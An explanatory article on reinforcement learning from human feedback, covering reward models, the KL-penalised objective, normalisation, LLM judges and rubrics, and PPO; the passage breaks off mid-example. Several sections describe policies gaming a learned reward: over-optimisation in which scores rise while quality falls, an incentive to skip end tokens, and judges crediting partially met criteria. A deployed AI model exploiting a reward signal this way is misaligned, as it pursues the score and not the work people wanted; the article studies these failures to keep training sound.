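# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models against a learned reward model, and how the training is kept stable

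## What is trained, what scores it, and what stability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for changing a language model's behavior after its initial training on large amounts of text. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, on comparisons in which people, or in some versions another AI system, marked the better of two responses. The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method became widely known with ChatGPT.

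A pretrained language model predicts the next word of a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers write examples of good responses and train on those, but for many qualities nobody can write down the criterion. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) gives the example of humour, for which it is very hard to set objective criteria. Readers can still usually pick the funnier of two replies, and RLHF needs only such comparisons.

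The training goes wrong easily, in several unrelated ways that are all called instability. Much of the recent evidence about them comes from a related method that uses a verifiable reward, which is a score from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training that the two methods use the same loop but have different best practices. Findings from one method therefore do not always apply to the other.

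### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action according to a policy and eventually receives a reward. In Chaudhari and colleagues' mapping to language models, the state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Text generation differs from most reinforcement learning problems in that the set of actions is huge (32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models) and the result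 of each action is certain, since the next state is just the old text plus the new token.

One prompt with one complete sampled response and its score makes an episode. The score usually arrives only at the end. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to write summaries, the reward model scored the finished summary and gave nothing for the tokens along the way. One can therefore also treat the whole response as a single action, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, observes that many implementations do. The two views agree on the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is the product of its token probabilities:

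$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

They part company over how to share out credit among the tokens, which matters later for the choice of algorithm.

RLHF typically starts with a model that has already been trained on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For this step, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labelers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already sometimes writes, so starting with a policy that writes good responses fairly often greatly reduces the sampling needed. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model, from which they measure the policy's drift. The SFT model usually also provides the reward model's initial weights and many of the responses that labelers compare.

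### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to have people rate responses from 1 to 10, which seems simpler than asking for comparisons. The ratings were abandoned because good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their grades drifted during training as they got used to the policy's newer output. Asking labelers to choose between responses avoids both problems, but requires a way to convert their choices into numbers.

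The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores like this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 3 about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

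$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the network scores the preferred response 3 points higher than the other, that pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it scores the preferred response 3 points lower, the pair adds about 3.05, and the gradient update raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, as does adding a different amount for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a 2.0 on one prompt is better than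 a 1.5 on another. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average 0.

The score is a stand-in for quality, learned from a limited set of comparisons. Researchers call it the proxy reward. They call the measure they treat as true quality, often new human judgements, the gold reward.

### The objective and its ideal solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why maximising only the average score would go wrong even with a flawless reward model. If one response has the highest score, the average is greatest when the policy gives that response probability 1, so the best policy under this objective writes the same text every time. Better exploration would not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum.

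So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy wrote, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the policy gives each of its own responses about 148 times the probability that the reference model does, the divergence is 5 nats. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. Because the penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, training code can include it in the reward of each episode,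 which becomes $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its text close to what the reward model was trained on. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also defined part of the task. Their labelers judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic.

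This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Take a single prompt $x$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

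The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, renormalised.

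An invented prompt with only three possible responses shows how $\beta$ works.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal at β = 1 | Ideal at β = 0.5 | Ideal at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 | over 0.999 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the ideal policy close to the reference model, and a small one brings back the collapse. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the ideal policy does too, whatever the reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry scores does not affect the ideal policy.

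The formula's $Z(x)$ term sums over every possible response, far too many to add up, so developers still have to approach $\pi^*$ through training, by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close this training came to the ideal policy on a toy task where an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the ideal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes, their trained policy's reward was still well below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. Rafailov and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning by rearranging the same formula into a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

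Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, with $\beta = 1$. Then $e^r$ is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training becomes a search for the network closest to this posterior. They suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework, since it degenerates without the penalty while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without it. They also concede that their account does not yet explain some regularities in real runs and gives little help in choosing settings. For stability, their most useful contribution is probably the distinction between aiming at the wrong distribution because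 the reward is wrong and failing to reach the right one because the optimisation is bad.

### Where the recipe came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks to generate melodies and molecular structures, with hand-written rules, such as those of music theory, as the reward. They did not fully trust these rules, so they kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and maximised $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}$, which is the objective above with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

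At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 and replaced the rules with a reward model trained on human choices. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's story continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Its summaries were less successful because the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and monitored their labelers more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to a wide range of instructions, and labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

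Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that drop the penalty, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. The closed-form solution does not describe runs without the penalty.

### One episode through the loop

In an invented episode, the training program picks a forum post about a flooded cellar and asks for a summary. In the rollout, the step that produces text to train on, the policy samples thirty tokens and then the end marker. The reward model takes in the post and summary and returns 1.3. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the log-ratios add up to 6 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.3, so the net reward is 1.0. A fourth network, the value model, had predicted 0.6 for this prompt. The advantage is the net reward minus this prediction, or 0.4. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that stops rewarding changes in a token's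 probability beyond a set range, then adjusts the policy's weights to make those tokens more likely. If the net reward had been 0.2, the advantage would have been −0.4 and PPO would have made them less likely. The same happens for hundreds of other episodes in the batch, after which the program discards the text and samples again from the changed policy. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 episodes for summaries. Usually the policy and the value model change throughout the run while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen, so the reward model scores text that looks less and less like what it was trained on.

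### Four meanings of stability

In the narrowest sense, stability means that the updates do not diverge. Gradients stay moderate, and no single step ruins the policy. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" and analyze instability in this sense. Suppose every response to an easy prompt scores about 5. Without a baseline, training strongly raises the probability of each sampled response, whether or not it was better than the alternatives, and the noise cancels only when averaged over very many samples. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline makes the gradient much less noisy without changing the optimal policy. A value model can supply this baseline, though it can also be hard to train.

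People also call training stable when the score keeps tracking quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens sooner when the optimiser works perfectly.

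Stable training should also leave behaviour outside the target unchanged. Labelers liked InstructGPT's responses, so its reward score was tracking quality reasonably well. But when Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO alone, the model got worse at reading comprehension, a sentence-completion test and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax".

Finally, repeated runs that differ only in their random seed should give similar results. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference model. In one comparison, a summariser trained on 60,000 human labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed largely to noise. Repeating runs with human judges is expensive, so many published comparisons rest on one run per method. A small difference between two such runs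 is weak evidence that one method is better.

Steady updates don't guarantee any of the rest. A coding error in the same project flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, but the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon produced only those, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

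This can happen without a bug. In a hypothetical run, a company trains a model to summarise customer emails. It periodically pays readers to compare the summaries with the SFT model's, and runs a translation test unrelated to the training.

| Step | Policy loss | Reward model's score | KL from reference (nats) | Readers prefer new summary | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | 50% | 35 |
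| 200 | −0.02 | 0.9 | 5 | 62% | 34 |
| 400 | −0.02 | 1.6 | 12 | 66% | 31 |
| 600 | −0.01 | 2.2 | 24 | 57% | 27 |
| 800 | −0.02 | 2.7 | 40 | 41% | 24 |

The loss stays smooth and the reward model's score rises throughout training. But after step 400 readers like the summaries less and less, and by step 800 they prefer those from the model the company started with. Translation starts to get worse earlier, while the summaries are still improving, so a team that checked only readers' opinions of the summaries would miss it.

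The loss is flat because of how it is calculated. In its simplest form, which Lambert gives as a few lines of code, the policy loss multiplies the log-probability of each sampled response by its advantage and averages over the batch. An advantage measures how much better or worse a response scored than expected, so the positive and negative ones roughly cancel, and the loss stays near zero whether the policy is getting better or worse. The calculation does not include the readers' verdicts or the translation test. Because this is a single run, the company does not know whether the peak at step 400 is due to its method or its random seed.

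## How the reward model turns a response into a number

Developers usually build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a linear layer with a single output. This layer produces a number at every token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used openly available models to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). In one summary from their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the first three tokens get −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, the question mark that closes the summary gets 0.24, and the end token gets 0.65.

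Only the number at the end token, 0.65, is used as the response's score. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses by their numbers at that token, so training doesn't directly constrain the numbers at other tokens, and they can't be read as scores. Huang and colleagues found that these other numbers are almost always negative. During reinforcement learning, the program adds the score to the last token's reward, while earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty.

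### Responses that never finish

In these runs, the policy can write at most 53 tokens per response. If a response reaches that limit without an end token, it has no position at which the reward model was trained to give a score. A common solution is to replace the score with a fixed −1. Ziegler and colleagues did this for story continuations with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and for summaries with no line break between tokens 55 and 75. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same for missing end tokens.

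But −1 is a penalty only if finished responses score higher. In Ziegler's project this was usually true, because the scores of the original model's responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Huang and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0 but did not adjust the spread, and on some prompts even decent finished summaries score far below −1. The table uses their scores for three summaries of one post. The last column assumes that the program appends the missing end token, scores the text and then subtracts 1.

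| Summary written by | Finished | Unfinished, fixed score of −1 | Unfinished, 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −3.4 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Human | −1.7 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Policy after PPO | 2.9 | −1.0 | 1.9 |

With the fixed score, the SFT model would gain 2.4 points on this post by leaving off the end token. This incentive is most dangerous early in training and on prompts where the policy cannot yet write anything that scores above −1. Huang and colleagues report that their policies did learn to end their summaries, and they credit this partly to using separate tokens for the end of a response and for padding. If a script uses one token for both, supervised training ignores the end token along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop.

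Subtracting a penalty lowers the score for stopping early by the same amount on every prompt. However, the reward model must still score text cut off mid-sentence, which labelers may never have compared, and a high score could outweigh the penalty. A fixed score of −10 would avoid both problems, but a few such scores in a batch would dominate the batch's mean and variance.

### Shifting, scaling and clipping

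The simplest normalisation shifts every score by the same constant. Huang and colleagues ran the reward model over the human-written summaries, computed the mean score and subtracted it from the final layer's bias. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ideal policy, so the shift matters mainly because other parts of the program use fixed numbers, such as the −1 above.

OpenAI's 2019 code also scaled the scores. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line study of that code, gives the formula. If the scores of the original model's responses have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

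$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Scores with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9 would need a gain $g$ of 0.53 and a bias $b$ of −2.5. Unlike a shift, this changes what the policy learns, because

$$g\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = g\left(r - \frac{\beta}{g}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient. A $\beta$ of 0.05 copied from someone else's script therefore means little unless you know the scale of their reward model's scores.

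Clipping replaces every score above a limit $c$ with $c$, and every score below $-c$ with $-c$. This keeps a single extreme score from dominating an update. However, all responses that scored above $c$ now have the same score, so training no longer favors the best of them.

### Reward whitening

Whitening rescales the rewards again during training, using the statistics of each minibatch (the part of a batch that goes into one update). The program has already combined the KL penalty and the score into one reward per token. It computes the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of all these rewards and replaces each one with

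$$\tilde r = \frac{r - m}{\sqrt{v + 10^{-8}}} + m$$

The last term puts the mean back. In the code this happens when the option `shift_mean` is false, although Hugging Face's description of the function has it the wrong way round. (PPO also whitens the advantages, without putting the mean back.)

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening and had GPT-3.5 compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The policies trained with whitening produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions had about the same win rate, so the difference seems to be due to length.

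The formula may explain why the summaries get shorter. Suppose every response in a minibatch has 50 tokens and a score of 2, and ignore the KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening turns the final reward of 2 into about 7.0 and each of the zeros into about −0.14, so each extra token carries a small penalty. Ten extra tokens lower the total by about 1.4, while one more point from the reward model raises it by about 3.6. If the average reward were negative, the penalty would become a small bonus for length. Nobody has tested this explanation in these runs, but it shows that a step meant only to normalize the rewards can change what the policy is trained to maximize.

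### How often the score is right

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each size.

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation pairs | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
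| Annotation batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Annotation batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| News articles, absent from training | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Larger models do better overall, but the choice of annotation batch matters more than size. The smallest model is no better than chance on batch 11 and beats both larger ones on batch 13. The validation pairs also cover many more combinations of source models, 241 against 47 in the training pairs.

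The labelers also recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. The largest model is right on 79.5% of the pairs marked 1 and 76.5% of those marked 9, but on only 58–59% of those marked 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and find the result odd. The scale looks more like a two-sided one, with 1 and 9 meaning a confident choice of one summary or the other. If so, the reward model does worst where the labelers were unsure. Either way, disagreement between people limits accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

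### Two flipped signs

Even an accurate reward model does harm if the program uses its score with the wrong sign, as in the 2019 run that produced only sexually explicit text. PPO maximises $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Flip the sign of that whole expression and the policy earns reward for moving away from the reference model. The result is gibberish, which anyone would notice. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually have this effect. In their run the flipped KL penalty presumably cancelled the first flip in the penalty term, so that the policy maximised

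$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-r/\beta}$. It favours text that has high probability under the reference model and a very low reward, so the output is fluent but very bad. The damage was greater because the reward model had learned the labelers' instructions well.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler stop the training run, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line. An easier safeguard is to send a few known good and bad responses through the complete reward calculation before the run starts. Sign errors are easy to make. For example, Hugging Face's worked example of this penalty adds $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the score instead of subtracting it.

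### Scores for text the reward model has not seen

As the policy's responses drift away from the text that the reward model was trained on, the reward model's accuracy on the old comparisons becomes a worse predictor of its accuracy on the new responses. The policy also moves towards whatever responses score highest, including those that the reward model overrates. A later section covers this exploitation.

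Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep the reward model up to date with the changing policy by collecting labels throughout the run. They sent samples from the current policy to labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. Labelers had to supply three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of the run, and training paused if they fell behind.

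Fresh labels made no difference for cheerful or vivid story continuations, where labelers split 50–50 and 48–52 between policies trained with and without them. They seemed to help with summaries. The paper's introduction says that labelers preferred the online policy on TL;DR 71% of the time, but its results table gives 64% for what appears to be the same comparison. The table gives 65% for news articles. These figures are not strong evidence, because the project's comparisons were noisy and the labelers tended to prefer copied sentences, a bias the team failed to catch during the run.

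Online collection made such failures harder to catch. By the time a quality check identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. A bug in any one part also stopped the whole process. The team recommended working in batches instead, which meant labeling samples, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then labeling samples from the new policy.

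### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Suppose a reward model gives the three likeliest responses to a prompt scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The order may be exactly right, which makes the model perfectly accurate on these responses, but the policy will learn very little from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this argument precise. For one prompt, the gradient of the average score is

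$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on that prompt. If every likely response scores close to $\bar r$, every term is close to zero. The important quantity is the reward variance, the average of $(r - \bar r)^2$ over the policy's own responses.

The harder part of the proof shows that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because low variance makes the higher derivatives small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result applies to both gold and proxy reward, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

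To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model's scores (the "gold reward") in place of human judgement and trained five other reward models on its preferences. These five ranked 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth used the gold rewards with the differences between them shrunk, which gave it an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.11. Policies trained on the sixth improved significantly more slowly in gold reward than those trained on less accurate models. After one epoch (one pass through the prompts), the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

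The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which was built to make the point, and this helps explain it. A comparison with the true scores is more persuasive. Their variance was only 0.26, and for the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. In longer runs with a learned reward model, however, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance is also not enough on its own. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true score did not rise with it.

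Differences in scale do not explain these results, because Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale first. Otherwise, multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100. A reward model's scores can vary widely overall and still barely differ between responses to the same prompt, if most of the variation is between easy and hard prompts. Some algorithms divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which enlarges small differences along with any noise in them.

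### Judges and rubrics

By 2026 many teams were replacing the trained scoring layer with a language model that writes out its verdict, often called a judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes training a judge to write principles suited to the prompt, then a critique of the responses, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response. A program extracts the scores from the text. Sampling several critiques and adding up each response's scores gives finer distinctions, since eight scores can add up to any whole number from 8 to 80.

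A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, with a weight $w_j$ for each. The judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, a response that meets the first and third scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, worked somewhat better.

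Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on plain 1–10 ratings scored 23.9%, and one trained on rubric-guided ratings scored 35.9%. A policy trained on ratings from a judge that saw a good reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%. The rubrics had themselves been written using reference answers, and the score fell to 32.0% when they were written without them. So much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers.

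A judge samples its verdict, so scoring the same response twice can give different results, and the policy may be rewarded for a lucky score. A trained scoring layer avoids this noise because it gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training national AI models, proposes measuring the noise by scoring unchanged responses repeatedly and comparing the variance of each response's scores with the variance between different responses. If the two variances are equal, averaging four calls per response cuts the noise variance to a quarter of the variance between responses, but takes four times the compute.

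Estimates of the noise differ widely. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings per response and found that they changed with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale, where small changes easily reorder responses. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, left judges out of its reward because their verdicts changed when repeated and when the candidates swapped places. By contrast, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found 98.3% agreement when a judge checked ten fixed answers against rubrics ten times each. Ten answers is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the noise depends heavily on the judge and the task.

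Ties are another problem, especially for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the judge adds nothing to the ranking if all the responses get the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that answered true or false for each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false answers in all four settings. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument about variance, although many of the differences between policies were no larger than the variation between runs. Checking all the criteria in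 one call used less compute than checking them separately, but it produced more ties in seven of eight settings and better policies in only six of the 16 comparisons.

Calling a judge repeatedly does not remove errors that it makes consistently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, wrongly credited 5.5% and wrongly refused 2.4%. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) recommends combining judges that disagree, or choosing ones that agree, to reduce noise without paying for a stronger model. Combining judges helps only where their mistakes differ. Mahmoud and colleagues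 found that a weak and a strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, most often crediting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

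## How PPO updates the policy

A reward model or judge scores a whole response, but the policy picks one token at a time. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) therefore uses a value model to help split the score into a separate advantage for each token. PPO is also meant to limit how much one batch of responses can change the policy, but the limit is looser than one would expect from its formula. When PPO fails on long responses, the value model is often the cause.

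### The policy gradient

Training should raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a small change in the weights does not alter the reward of any particular response. It only alters how often the policy writes that response, so the gradient acts on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

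The second step uses the rule $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ to turn a sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute, into an average over the policy's own responses that can be estimated by sampling. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient splits into one term per token.

In this form every token gets credit for the whole reward, which makes the estimate very noisy. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the program can drop those. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before token $t$. The program can also subtract any baseline $b(s_t)$ that does not depend on the choice of token $t$, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

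$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t)\,\nabla \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

PPO's baseline is $V(s_t)$, the value model's prediction of the reward still to come. What remains after the subtraction is an advantage:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* lists six quantities that could take the place of $A_t$, starting with the total reward. In theory, the exact advantage gives the least noise of the six, but it is unknown, so PPO has to estimate it.

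### From one score to four advantages

After the reward model has scored the responses from the rollout, the program runs the same text through the policy, the reference model and the value model, and stores the log-probabilities and predicted values. These stored numbers stay fixed for the rest of the iteration, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of the same course. At each gradient step, the program recomputes only the current policy's log-probabilities and the value model's predictions.

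Take an invented response of four tokens, the last of which is the end marker. It scores 1.5, and $\beta$ is 0.05. As a formula, the per-token rewards described earlier are:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} \text{score} & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Next the program measures how far each token changed the outlook. If the predicted reward still to come was 1.0 before the third token and 1.2 after it, and the token cost 0.02 in KL penalty, then things went 0.18 better than predicted. This surprise is called the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the current surprise and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

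$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Language-model training normally sets $\gamma = 1$, so that a reward counts the same however many tokens away it is. With $\lambda = 0.95$, and a value of zero after the end marker, the episode looks like this:

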